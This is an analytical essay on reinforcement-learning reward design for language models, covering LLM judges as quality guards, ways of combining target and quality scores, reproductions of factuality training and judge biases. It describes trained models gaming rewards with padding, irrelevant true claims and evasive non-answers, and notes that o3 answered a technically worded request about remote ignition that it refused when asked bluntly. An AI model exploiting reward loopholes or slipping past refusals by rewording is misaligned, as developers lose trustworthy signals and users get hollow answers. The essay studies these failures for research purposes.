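With no detail term, adding the judge to the precision reward raised the win rate by 10.9 points, to 54.4%. It also lowered precision by 1.6 points and left each answer with one fewer supported claim on average. When the reward also included the detail term at 0.01, adding the judge lowered precision further, from 74.5% to 67.1%. Some of that drop is probably harmless. General statements are easy to get right, so an answer that leaves them out has lower precision even if its statements about the question are just as accurate.

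The problem returns in the last row, where the detail term has ten times the weight. The answers contain 11.4 more supported claims than in the row above, with almost the same precision, but the win rate is 6.1 points lower. The extra claims add 0.1 × ln(45.2/33.8), or about 0.029, to the reward. A win adds 0.1, so the longer answer raises the expected reward as long as it lowers the chance of winning by less than 29 percentage points. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the same claims add only 0.0029, so the chance must fall by less than 2.9 points. The observed fall lies between these limits, although it was measured with GPT-4o and not the judge used in training. The judge's verdict still had some effect, because the win rate was 8.8 points higher than with the light detail term and no judge.

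Chen and colleagues chose the version with precision and the judge as their main model. In an example about Bellevue Hospital in New York, the reference model gave a wrong founding year and founder, and listed the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine as a psychiatrist there. The trained model left out uncertain details and added some that the reference model had omitted, including the street address. Its answer still contained padding, giving both the address and the founding year twice.

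The main model's quality is better described as preserved than improved. Its win rate was 65.2% on one set of questions and 59.8% on biographies, but between 50.4% and 52.8% on three other sets and 47.1% on a set of especially hard questions. The fine-tuned model already had an average win rate of 51.0% before reinforcement learning began. The study had no human evaluation because the team considered it too expensive, at an estimated four dollars per answer. The evaluation judge, GPT-4o, is stronger than the training judge, but it made the same kind of comparison that the reward had trained the policy to win. The table also gives only one figure per setting, so a difference as small as 1.6 points of precision may be noise. The 10.9-point difference in win rate is more convincing, especially because adding the judge also raised the win rate, by 14.9 points, when the reward included the light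 detail term.

### Training on fixed pairs

Chen and colleagues also tried direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers collected in advance. They sampled ten answers to each question, picked the two with the largest gap in precision, and trained the model to favour the more precise one. Accurate answers tend to be shorter, so the model could have learned simply to write less. To prevent this, they used only pairs whose lengths differed by about 10% or less.

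DPO reached 67.8% precision, about the same as GRPO with the judge, but its win rate was only 37.8%. Chen and colleagues credit GRPO's better result to both their reward and online training, in which the model learns from its own current answers. The comparison doesn't separate the two, because the judge had no role in choosing the DPO pairs. GRPO rewarded for precision alone is a closer comparison to DPO, and its win rate was 43.5%. Of the 16.6-point gap between DPO and GRPO with the judge, 5.7 points remain when neither method uses a judge, and the other 10.9 came from adding the judge.

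### The October 2026 reproduction

Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, tried to reproduce five methods of training for accuracy, including Meta's, and did not fully reproduce any of them. For Meta's method, they used the same starting model, the published fine-tuning data and 3,706 of the roughly 4,000 reinforcement learning questions. But they ran only 400 training steps, 11% of the original number, and trained a small set of added parameters (a LoRA adapter) instead of the whole model.

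| Questions | Study | Precision, before and after | Supported claims, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | Chen and colleagues | 25.9% → 47.1% | 10.3 → 14.8 |
| Biographies | Amatya and colleagues | 35.8% → 36.9% | 12.1 → 10.9 |
| Factual instructions | Chen and colleagues | 60.2% → 79.7% | 30.7 → 36.9 |
| Factual instructions | Amatya and colleagues | 61.9% → 64.7% | 20.0 → 18.1 |

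Precision rose by 1.1 and 2.8 points, compared with about 20 in the original, and the answers lost detail instead of gaining it. The average training reward rose by only 0.014 between the first and last 80 steps, while single batches fluctuated by up to 0.9. Amatya and colleagues accept that this result shows the limits of about a tenth of the training, not of the method itself.

That first run had left out the judge term, so the team trained again with the full reward and the same data and budget.

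The judge preferred the new model's answers to the reference model's in about a third of cases, and nothing else changed measurably. With the judge term, precision was 34.2% on biographies (36.0% without it) and 62.5% on factual instructions (63.1% without it). On two tests with short questions, about 80% of the answers got the same grade in both runs, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant.

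Amatya and colleagues point out that the judge term contributed only about 0.03 to an average reward of about 0.3. But GRPO responds only to differences in reward within a group, so the term's average contribution is a poor measure of its influence. The flat reward better explains the lack of benefit. If training hardly increases the total reward, we can't tell whether one part of that reward works.

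The short training run doesn't explain the whole gap between the studies, because part of the gap appeared before reinforcement learning began. In the original study, fine-tuning alone raised precision by 10.6 points on biographies and 9.9 on factual instructions. In the reproduction, the fine-tuned model scored within half a point of the untrained one on both. Neither study isolates the cause, but the teams used different biography questions and different setups for checking claims, and the untrained model's precision on biographies differed by about ten points between the studies.

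### True claims that don't answer the question

The reproduction is more informative about what the accuracy score leaves out. Amatya and colleagues had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the question. In 36% of the biographies written by the model trained with Meta's method, at least one claim was supported but irrelevant. Some answers closely resembled the one about Leon Wildes. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, the model said it had no information and described what garden designers generally do. That answer scored 0.93 on the precision term. When asked about a humorist called Shaolin, the model described the Shaolin Temple in China, and the answer scored 0.84.

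These examples come from the run without the judge term, but a bonus of 0.1 might not have prevented them. A rollout that attempted a real biography of Suarez and got 10 of 30 claims right would receive a reward of 10/31 + 0.1, or about 0.42, even if the judge preferred it to the reference answer. That is less than half the reward for the answer about garden designers in general.

The 36% figure does not show that the reward caused the irrelevant claims. Among the models that wrote long answers, between 36% and 46% of each model's biographies contained such claims, so Meta's method was at the bottom of the range. Amatya and colleagues also found that biographies with more irrelevant claims earned a higher average reward, but they pooled answers about different people, whereas GRPO compares answers to the same question.

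Removing irrelevant claims from the count lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on factual instructions for every model that wrote long answers. Meta's method lost less precision than the untrained model on biographies (4.1 points against 6.8) but more on factual instructions (15.3 against 12.7). The true losses are probably smaller, because some relevant claims seem to have been labelled irrelevant. Two members of the team labelled 300 claims by hand, and where they agreed, they confirmed 99% of the "relevant" labels but only 55% of the "irrelevant" ones.

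The reproduction gives good reason to doubt that the recipe works reliably on a small budget and that a high VeriScore means an answer is useful. It doesn't refute the finding that the judge protected quality in Meta's full-length runs, because it didn't repeat the GPT-4o comparison of models trained with and without the judge.

*Only Say What You Know* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides some independent support for the gain in accuracy, though only on some models. It used reinforcement learning with a VeriScore reward as a baseline for its own method and measured F1, which combines precision with the number of supported claims. Average F1 rose from 61.5 to 68.0 on Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 69.2 on Qwen3-14B, but fell by about half a point on each of two smaller Qwen3 models. F1 does not measure relevance, so these results provide no evidence about the judge.

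Luo and colleagues got almost the same average on Llama, 68.1, with the reward from *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025). That reward is 1 if evidence supports everything in the answer and 0 otherwise, and the method relies on a KL penalty instead of a judge to preserve quality.

### The reference answer as a benchmark for quality

Comparing each rollout with the reference model's answer suits a judge that only has to preserve quality. When the policy's answers become worse than the reference model's, some rollouts lose the comparison and the update favours those that win. Once nearly all rollouts win, the verdicts in a group are usually the same, so the target reward determines the update. If four rollouts each have an independent 50% chance of winning, all four get the same verdict in 12.5% of groups, compared with about 66% if the chance is 90%.

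Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Eat Your Precision*, used such a comparison as the whole reward on medical questions. They started with a rubric reward, which measures how many of the listed criteria an answer covers. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on it wrote answers almost four times as long as before, and its win rate against the reference model was 3.1%. They then replaced the rubric score with a judge's verdict of 1 for a win over the reference answer, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The judge compared the answers on rubric coverage, factual correctness and whether the content was necessary.

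With this reward, the win rate rose to 65.4%, as judged by GPT-5.4, which was not used in training. Coverage of the rubric was 27.5%, compared with 22.6% for the reference model and 35.7% for the model trained on coverage. The comparison reward therefore preserved overall quality well, but coverage improved much less than when the model was trained on it directly. This supports combining it with a reward for the target behaviour, as Chen and colleagues did. The exact win rate depends on the evaluator's instructions, and a different prompt raised it to 80.8%.

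### A preference model as the guard

A guard can also score each answer separately, without a reference answer. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Wang and colleagues at Baidu, 2025) uses this approach. Its target reward combines how many facts from a verified list the answer covers, how often it contradicts that list, and how likely its claims are to be true. The researchers add 0.1 times the score of a general preference model, a conventional reward model with one billion parameters. They considered the usual KL penalty unsuitable because they trained directly from a pretrained model, and they wanted the preference model to keep the policy from drifting into low-quality text.

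The preference model's score rose from 0.1 to 0.8 during training, but the model was too weak a guard to preserve quality when the target reward was poor. When Li and colleagues based the target reward entirely on the truth of the claims, the policy became overcautious. On one benchmark, its coverage of expected facts fell from 66% to 37%. Its win rates on two others were 36.8% and 15.3%, even though the preference model was still part of the reward. Moving half of the target reward's weight from truth to the verified list raised those win rates to 94.6% and 65.5%.

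The evaluator ranked answers by factuality and comprehensiveness, which the target reward also covers, so these win rates are not an independent measure of general quality. Li and colleagues did not test the same reward with and without the preference model. In a later experiment, they started from an instruction-tuned model and replaced the preference model with a KL penalty. The win rates were 97.6% and 67.1%, so a preference model was not essential in that setting.

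## How should the quality score be combined with the target score?

A developer who trains with both a target score and a judge's quality score has to choose a rule for combining them. The rule determines how much quality the policy can give up for a better target score. Suppose the policy writes four answers to the same prompt, each with a target score $t$ and a quality score $q$ between 0 and 1:

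| Answer | t | q | Weighted sum: t + 0.1q | Product: t × q | Gate: t if q ≥ 0.5, otherwise 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.2 | **1.02** | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.88 | **0.64** | 0.80 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.45 | **0.90** |

Each rule gives the highest reward to a different answer. B is the right choice if the developer cares equally about both scores, and D is right if quality only has to stay acceptable. A sum with a small weight on quality rewards A most, though hardly any developer would want that answer.

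### What a weighted sum lets the policy trade

The simplest rule is

$$r = t + wq$$

where the weight $w$ works as an exchange rate. With $w = 0.1$, a whole point of quality is worth a tenth of a point on the target. The policy gains by turning a perfect answer into a useless one, provided this raises the target score by more than 0.1. Compared with B, answer A gives up 0.6 of quality, worth 0.06, and gains 0.2 on the target.

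A has the highest reward for weights below 1/3, B for weights between 1/3 and 3, and C for weights above 3. D's scores lie exactly halfway between those of A and B, so D never has the highest reward alone and only ties with both at a weight of 1/3. A developer who wants as much of the target behaviour as possible while keeping quality at 0.5 or more can't specify that with any fixed weight.

The judge's influence also depends on the spread of its scores within a group, multiplied by the weight. In the example, the standard deviation is 0.187 for the target scores and 0.274 for the quality scores. With a weight of 0.1, the quality term has a spread of 0.027, about a seventh of the target's. If the judge scored all four answers between 0.78 and 0.82, the same weight would have almost no effect. The factuality reward, with its bonus of 0.1 for the judge's verdict, was a sum of this kind.

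Giving a weak quality score more weight can backfire. In *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Automatic metrics scored each diagram on whether it obeyed the notation's rules, how easy it was to understand and how faithful it was to the description. The team tried six reward functions in 48 configurations and evaluated the results on 105 descriptions.

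For diagram generation, equal weights did better than every tested scheme that emphasised one kind of quality. Giving one score extra weight did not improve that score, and it could make the model collapse into producing a narrow range of poor diagrams. A penalty for invalid diagrams made this collapse less likely for Qwen but had no measurable effect on Llama. The result may not carry over to ordinary answers, because the scores came from programs rather than LLM judges and diagrams must obey much stricter rules than prose, but it is still a reason to test a weighting before relying on it.

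### Weights that adjust during training

One way to make influence less dependent on spread is to normalise each score before adding. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, proposed this in January 2026 as a replacement for the usual practice of adding the rewards and then running GRPO on the total. The name stands for group reward-decoupled normalization policy optimization. With two rewards and a weight $v$ on quality, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

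$$A_i = \frac{t_i - \bar t}{\sigma_t} + v\,\frac{q_i - \bar q}{\sigma_q}$$

where $\bar t$ and $\bar q$ are the group's means and $\sigma_t$ and $\sigma_q$ its standard deviations. A second normalisation, across all the prompts in the batch, then keeps the advantages at a stable size however many rewards there are. Without that step, training occasionally failed.

With $v = 1$, the four answers get advantages of −0.39, +0.73, −0.51 and +0.17 before the batch step, so the update reinforces B most. Within one group, the ranking is the same as for a weighted sum with $w = v\sigma_t/\sigma_q$, here 0.68. GDPO is therefore still a weighted sum, with a weight that changes from group to group. It doesn't protect quality by itself, and with $v = 0.1$, A ranks first again.

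Liu and colleagues' main criticism of ordinary GRPO is that it discards information. With two rollouts and two rewards that are each 0 or 1, totals of 0 and 1 give advantages of −0.71 and +0.71 (they use the sample standard deviation; the population version would give ±1). Totals of 0 and 2 give the same advantages, although the second rollout now satisfies both requirements. GDPO gives ±0.71 in the first case and ±1.41 in the second.

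They also give an example of three rollouts with rewards (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), so every total is 1. GRPO then has no training signal, but they write that GDPO still would. This is wrong when the weights are equal, because the two sets of normalised scores are exact opposites and cancel. The same happens whenever two equally weighted rewards add up to the same total for every rollout.

GDPO did modestly better than GRPO in their experiments, which trained small models to call external tools, with one reward for correct calls and one for the required format. Over five runs, a 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correctly formatted outputs with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. A third version, which subtracted the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation, reached 29.3% accuracy but never learned the format.

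Separate normalisation has a drawback for a quality guard: it divides the judge's scores by their own standard deviation, which magnifies small differences. If the scores differ by only 0.01, which is probably noise, that difference counts as much as a real difference in the target score. He, Bi and colleagues (2026) point out in *SAW* that this happens to any reward that the policy has nearly mastered.

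To fix this, they recompute the weights at every training step, making each reward's weight proportional to its coefficient of variation over the batch (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If a whole batch looked like the four answers, the coefficients would be 0.23 for the target and 0.46 for quality, so quality would get about two thirds of the weight and B would win.

One of their tests comes close to training a narrow behaviour with a quality guard. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to summarise posts from the website Reddit, with an LLM judge scoring conciseness and quality from 0 to 10:

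| Method | Quality | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.34 | 7.35 |
| GRPO, equal weights | 8.71 | 9.49 |
| GRPO, changing weights | 9.15 | 9.65 |
| GDPO, equal weights | 9.10 | 9.70 |
| GDPO, changing weights | 9.35 | 9.72 |

Changing the weights during training improved quality more than it improved conciseness, and in the tool-calling test it added less than 3% to the time per training step. But the same judge, with the same instructions, gave both the rewards and the final scores, so some of the gain could come from fitting that judge.

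I expect the method to work better for two skills the policy is still learning than for a quality score meant only to keep quality from falling. When quality stays high across rollouts, the scores vary little relative to their mean (a low coefficient of variation), so the method lowers their weight. The weight rises again only after some rollouts get worse. He et al. note that developers can multiply the changing weights by fixed priorities, which would reduce the problem.

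A constraint adjusts the weight for a different reason. The developer sets a minimum $c$ for average quality, and training maximises

$$\text{average } t + \lambda\,(\text{average } q - c)$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ rises while average quality is below $c$ and falls while quality is above $c$, but it never goes below zero. Such a term is usually called a Lagrangian. *Safe RLHF* (2023) is an early example for language models. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes it as treating safety as a cost under a Lagrangian constraint.

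At any given step, this is a weighted sum with weight $\lambda$. Suppose the minimum average quality is 0.5, $\lambda$ starts at 0.1 and the policy writes only answers like A. If each update adds a tenth of the quality shortfall to $\lambda$, then $\lambda$ grows by 0.03 per update and passes 1/3 after eight updates, at which point B gets a higher reward than A. As the policy moves towards B, average quality rises above 0.5 and $\lambda$ starts to fall. Once it drops below 1/3, A gets the higher reward again, so $\lambda$ hovers around 1/3.

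The developer no longer has to guess how much quality to trade for target score, but the constraint applies only to average quality. A policy that writes A half the time and B half the time has an average quality of 0.5 and an average target score of 0.9, the same as a policy that always writes D, so both satisfy the constraint. In practice, a policy might write excellent answers to easy prompts and poor ones to hard prompts and still satisfy it.

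### Making large losses cost more

A developer can also keep adding the scores together but transform the quality score nonlinearly first, so that a large loss in quality lowers the total disproportionately more than a small one. Jeong, Park and Yu (2026), in *Right at My Level*, did this while training a 4-billion-parameter model to simplify English, Japanese, Korean and Chinese texts for language learners. The target was a high share of words at or below the learner's level. A second reward measured whether the rewritten text preserved the original's meaning. The third came from a 14-billion-parameter judge, which compared the rewritten text with the original and scored its coherence. The vocabulary reward had a weight of 2, and the other two had a weight of 1 each.

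With the judge's score $s$ rescaled to between 0 and 1, the main part of the coherence reward is

$$\max\left(1 - \left(\frac{1-s}{0.4}\right)^2,\; 0\right)$$

A drop from 1.0 to 0.9 lowers the reward by about 0.06, while a drop from 0.7 to 0.6 lowers it by 0.44. The policy can therefore trade a little fluency for easier words, but the penalty rises steeply as the text gets worse. At 0.6 the reward reaches zero, and further deterioration doesn't lower it. Answers A and D from the example would both get zero, although D is much better. The full formula also subtracts a small amount for difficult words carried over from the original, to discourage copying.

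Jeong and colleagues write that a linear penalty consistently led to less natural text, but they give no figures for it. They did measure what happened without the coherence reward:

| Model | Words at the right level | Meaning preserved | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.2 | 69.5 | 88.7 |
| Trained without the coherence reward | 88.6 | 79.4 | 54.6 |
| Trained with all three rewards | 76.0 | 80.6 | 83.1 |

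The judge prevented most of the loss in coherence but lowered the target score by 12.6 points. The result is more convincing because the coherence scores came from two larger models that were not used in training. The fully trained model is still 5.6 points less coherent than the untrained one. Some of that gap may come from the test, because the graders compare each text with the original and tend to give lower scores to larger changes.

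### Multiplying the scores

Under the product rule, $r = tq$, equal proportional changes in the two scores have the same effect, so if an answer's quality halves, its target score must double to keep the reward the same. The policy therefore gains most by raising whichever score is lower. For answer A, raising quality by 0.1 adds 0.10 to the reward, while lowering the target score by 0.1 subtracts only 0.02. Answers C and D have the same two scores swapped, so they receive the same reward.

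How well this protects quality depends on how the judge uses its scale. Suppose a lenient judge never gives less than 0.8, so each quality score $q$ in the example becomes $0.8 + 0.2q$. The products are then 0.84 for A, 0.77 for B, 0.49 for C and 0.81 for D, so A scores highest. In a weighted sum, the extra 0.8 would cancel when GRPO subtracts the group's mean, but the narrower range would still weaken the quality term.

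Multiplying the two scores also causes a problem if the target reward can be negative. A rollout with a target reward of −1 gets −0.9 if its quality is 0.9 but only −0.2 if its quality is 0.2, so among failures, training favours the badly written ones. Shifting the target reward so that its minimum is zero avoids this.

Han, Shi and colleagues (2026) use that reversal deliberately in *Correct Is Not Enough*. They trained a planner, a model that writes out reasoning for a second, frozen model to use. Half of the reward was whether the frozen model solved the task. The other half was a quality score for the reasoning, multiplied by how much the reasoning changed the frozen model's success rate. So reasoning that reads well but misleads the frozen model gets a larger penalty than reasoning that is obviously bad.

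In their experiments on programming tasks, they compared adding with multiplying. With a 7-billion-parameter planner, rewarding success alone gave an average score of 52.3%. Adding the quality score gave 51.6%, and multiplying the quality score by the change in success rate gave 54.9%. The comparison favours multiplication, but the multiplied reward also used extra information, because measuring the change in success rate took several additional runs of the frozen model per rollout.

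### OpenAI's safe-completions

The best-known example of multiplying the scores is the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-5, which Yuan and colleagues at OpenAI described in August 2025. Earlier methods handled the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness differently. *Constitutional AI* mixed preference data for helpfulness with preference data for harmlessness. OpenAI's *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) broke the safety policy into separate clauses, which gave the model more detailed feedback than a single preference score.

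OpenAI's models had usually learned to decide from the prompt whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues show how brittle this was by comparing o3's responses to two requests for the same details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance. The model fully answered the more technically worded request and refused the blunter one outright.

Safe-completion training grades the answer instead. One reward model gives it a safety score $s$, which is 1 for full compliance with the relevant policy, 0 for a severe or definite violation, and something in between for minor or borderline violations. Another gives it a helpfulness score $h$. An answer can earn a high $h$ by doing what the user asked, or by explaining a refusal well and suggesting safe alternatives. The reward is

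$$r = h \cdot s$$

A dangerous answer gets zero reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal is safe but unhelpful, so its reward is small. If a bare refusal scores 0.1 for helpfulness and a refusal with useful alternatives scores 0.6, those scores are also their rewards, because $s = 1$ for both. The reward therefore favours the most helpful answer that stays within the rules.

Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI fine-tuned the model on examples that followed the same approach. A model with access to the safety policy wrote them, choosing among a direct answer, a partial answer without operational detail, and a refusal that redirects the user. A judge removed unsafe examples.

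The team trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with the older refusal method and one with safe-completions. Both versions had the same architecture, pretraining data, amount of safety training and other post-training data. The team tested them on about 9,000 anonymised ChatGPT prompts, more than half of which concerned illicit activity, and sampled four answers to each. A reasoning model classified the user's intent as benign, dual-use or malicious, marked each answer safe or unsafe, and rated the safe ones for helpfulness from 1 to 4.

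The safe-completion model was safer than the refusal model on dual-use prompts, where the same information could serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose. The two models were about equally safe overall on benign and malicious prompts, though the safe-completion model was slightly less safe on malicious requests about illicit activity. It was slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use prompts, and more helpful by over a point on malicious ones. When it gave an unsafe answer, the harm was usually less severe. On a separate set of 620 prompts related to biological risks, it matched the refusal model's safety and was about half a point more helpful.

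The large gain on malicious prompts owes something to the rating scale, which gives a flat refusal 1 and a refusal with safety information 2. A model that explains its refusals will therefore gain about a point even if it gives no more help with the request. Human reviewers provide better evidence, because they compared answers directly and never saw OpenAI's policy. Three to five of them judged each pair of answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour:

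| Model | Share of answers rated safe | Share of comparisons in which it was more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | 87% | 30% |
| Safe-completions | 90% | 53% |
| o3 | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 90% | 56% |

In the controlled pair, the reviewers rated a third fewer answers clearly unsafe. They rated half as many answers clearly unsafe for GPT-5 Thinking as for o3, but this is weaker evidence because those two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

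This is good evidence that the whole method works better than refusal training. It is weaker evidence for multiplying the scores, because the controlled comparison changed both the fine-tuning examples and the reward. Yuan and colleagues didn't train a version with $h + s$, or with a gate on safety, so grading the answer instead of the prompt may have caused most of the improvement.

### Gates

With a gate, the policy gets the target reward only if quality reaches a threshold $c$:

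$$r = \begin{cases} t & \text{if } q \ge c \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The policy can lower quality to the threshold without losing reward. Moving from B to D raises the reward from 0.8 to 0.9 while quality falls from 0.8 to 0.5. Below the threshold, no target score is high enough to compensate. A threshold suits a developer who can define acceptable quality and doesn't need answers to be better than that.

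The hard threshold makes the rule sensitive to errors by the judge. If the judge's score for D varies around 0.5 and falls below it half the time, D's average reward is 0.45, well below B's 0.8. Random errors therefore encourage the policy to keep its quality score safely above the threshold. If every rollout in a group fails the gate, all the rewards are zero and the policy learns nothing from that prompt, which makes a strict threshold risky early in training. NVIDIA's bonus for short responses in *Nemotron 3 Nano* avoided this by setting the threshold relative to the group.

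Liu and colleagues compared gates with weights on mathematics problems. They used two simple checks as rewards, giving 1 for a correct final answer and 1 for a response of at most 4,000 tokens. Brevity was the narrow behaviour, which was easy to learn, and training for it could reduce correctness. With equal weights, a 1.5-billion-parameter model earned almost the full length reward within about 100 training steps, while its correctness dropped.

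Lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference in a 7-billion-parameter model. On AIME, a set of competition problems, the share of responses over the length limit changed by at most 1.3 percentage points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly reduced the pressure to keep responses short. Liu and colleagues attribute this to the difference in difficulty between the two goals. GRPO's normalisation is another reason. If every rollout for a hard problem is wrong, the rewards differ only in the length term, and dividing by their standard deviation cancels the weight on length, so a weight of 0.25 favours short wrong answers as strongly as a weight of 1.

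A gate removes that push. Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only to responses that were also correct, so a short wrong answer earned nothing:

| 7-billion-parameter model on AIME | Accuracy | Responses over 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, ordinary length reward | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, ordinary length reward | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gated length reward | 53.3% | 29.2% |
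| GDPO, gated length reward | 57.7% | 12.3% |

Only the last version gave responses that were both shorter and more accurate than the original model's. The gate let more long responses through, as expected when correctness comes first. Weights also became more useful with the gate, because lowering the weight on length now steadily increased the share of long responses. An exact check of a mathematical answer is much more reliable than a judge's opinion of quality, so a judge-based gate may work less well.

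Gates can also be soft. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences*, used one to train the model that writes answers in the search function of RedNote, a Chinese social media platform. They divided their criteria into basic requirements, such as factual grounding, consistency and correct format, and softer aims, such as richness and conciseness. If the basic scores are $s_1, \dots, s_m$ and the weighted average of the softer scores is $U$, the reward is

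$$R = U \cdot \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + \delta}{1 + \delta}\right)^{1/m}$$

with $\delta = 0.01$. The small constant keeps the calculation stable when a score is zero. The gate also weakens as the list of requirements grows, because the formula takes an average. If there is only one requirement and the answer fails it completely, about 1% of the reward is left. With six requirements, five perfect scores and one complete failure leave 46%. An answer with invented facts and a perfect $U$ would then beat a sound one whose $U$ is 0.4.

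Wu and colleagues compared this gated version with a weighted sum of the same scores. The gated version scored higher on six of the seven groups of criteria. For example, it reached 0.984 on avoiding hallucination, against 0.971 for the sum and 0.918 for the model before reinforcement learning. They write that the sum improved the softer aims at the expense of the basic ones, but all three groups of basic requirements also ended higher than they began under the sum. The reward system produced these scores, so they are limited evidence about either rule.

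Expert annotators also preferred the gated model's answers in a blind comparison on 1,000 queries. In a live test against the production model, which had no reinforcement learning, the gated model reduced the share of searches that users had to repeat or rephrase by 2.81%. This result supports the training as a whole but doesn't show whether a gate works better than a sum.

The gate protects only the scores it checks. In RedNote's reward, it checks the basic requirements but not general usefulness. Preserving quality while training a narrow behaviour requires making the target reward conditional on the judge's score.

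### When the judge's score drops out

None of these rules helps if the judge gives every rollout in a group the same score. Suppose it gives all four answers 0.8. The sum adds the same amount to each reward, which GRPO removes when it subtracts the mean. The product multiplies every reward by 0.8, which GRPO cancels when it divides by the standard deviation. All four answers pass the gate, and with separate normalisation every quality advantage is zero. Under each rule, A now gets the highest advantage, as it would without a judge.

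Han and colleagues prove a version of this for their own reward. Let $p$ be the frozen model's success rate with a given piece of reasoning and $p_0$ its success rate without any. If the judge gives all the reasoning in a group the same score $c$, the expected reward is

$$0.5\,p + 0.5\,c\,(p - p_0) = 0.5\,(1 + c)\,p - 0.5\,c\,p_0$$

The last term is the same for every rollout, and $0.5(1+c)$ is positive, so the ranking depends only on $p$ and the judge does not affect which reasoning the update reinforces.

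They observed something close to this when they replaced their specially trained scorer with an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, which gave 95.5% of the samples its top score. The resulting planner scored 51.5% on the programming tasks, slightly below the 52.3% from rewarding success alone. Giving such a judge more weight in a sum wouldn't have helped in groups where every score was equal, because there was no difference to enlarge.

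## What do judges get wrong before any training against them?

A judge affects training only when it gives rollouts different scores, and it can do harm when the scores differ for the wrong reasons, such as one answer citing more sources. Researchers find such errors by giving a fixed judge a fixed set of answers and changing one thing at a time, such as the order of two answers or the tone of one. Judges from 2025 and 2026 still make most of the errors that Zheng and colleagues described in 2023, though some judges make them far more often than others.

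### Which errors cancel

Suppose an answer has a true quality $q_i$ between 0 and 1, and the judge gives it the score

$$\hat q_i = q_i + b + e_i + s z_i$$

$b$ is an error the judge makes on every rollout for the prompt, such as general harshness, and $e_i$ is a random error. The last term adds an undeserved bonus $s$ for some feature, where $z_i$ is 1 if the rollout has the feature and 0 if not.

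GRPO subtracts the group's mean, which removes the shared offset $b$. The random errors push in different directions from one group to the next, so they mostly slow learning. But the bonus consistently raises the reward of rollouts with the feature relative to rollouts without it, so the policy learns to produce the feature more often. If citations lower an answer's true quality by 0.1 but earn a bonus of 0.2, the judge's reward favours citations by 0.1.

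Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, give a similar rule for judges that only accept or reject. Let $\rho^+$ be the false-positive rate, the share of bad answers that the judge accepts, and $\rho^-$ the share of good answers that it rejects. Good answers then earn more than bad ones by an average of

$$J = 1 - \rho^+ - \rho^-$$

A judge that accepts 20% of bad answers and rejects 10% of good ones has a $J$ of 0.7, so its training signal is weaker than a perfect judge's but still favours good answers. This holds only if the errors don't depend on anything else in the answer. If the judge accepts bad answers that open with a certain phrase, the policy can learn to open with it. In the arithmetic experiments in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026), wrongly rejecting certain kinds of correct answer had effects similar to random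 noise, whereas wrongly accepting certain kinds of incorrect answer could stall training or ruin the model.

### Harsh and lenient judges

Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 judges score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a national exam's scale of 0 to 1000. The harshest judge's average score was 219 points below the most lenient judge's. Yet the judges' scores correlated about equally well with human scores, at 0.47 to 0.56. Replacing a judge with a newer version shifted scores by up to 133 points.

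In *Pander Score*, Botas, de Font-Reaulx and Hewitt (2026) found a comparable gap between judges when they measured sycophancy. Their score measures how far a model's expressed support for a claim moves with the user's apparent belief. A score of 20 means the support moves about a fifth as far as the belief does. Two judges estimate the support from the text. On prompts that assign a task, every model's score was 6 to 34 points higher with GPT-5.4-mini as the only judge than with Gemini 3 Flash as the only judge. The ranking changed only among models that were statistically tied. A higher score means more sycophancy, so the gap doesn't show which judge would rate quality more generously.

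A constant difference in severity between judges cancels within the group when a developer adds the quality score to the target score, but it matters when the quality score is a gate that answers must pass. Sunkavalli's 219-point gap between the harshest and most lenient judges is about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, so an answer that gets 0.30 from the harshest judge might get 0.52 from the most lenient and pass a threshold of 0.5.

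The usual correction is to have people score a sample of answers and adjust the judge's scale to match their scores. Sunkavalli found that 30 to 100 essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration can remove. Averaging several scores from the same judge made the result steadier but not more accurate. A developer who uses a gate should keep the judge's version fixed, because an update can move answers across the threshold.

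### Order of presentation

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers from MT-Bench, showing each pair in both orders. Without order bias, the answer shown first would win half the time. The first answer's share of wins differed from half by 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for the small Qwen 3 8B. Qwen 3 8B was also one of the most consistent judges when the same question was repeated in the same order, so repeating a question doesn't reveal this bias.

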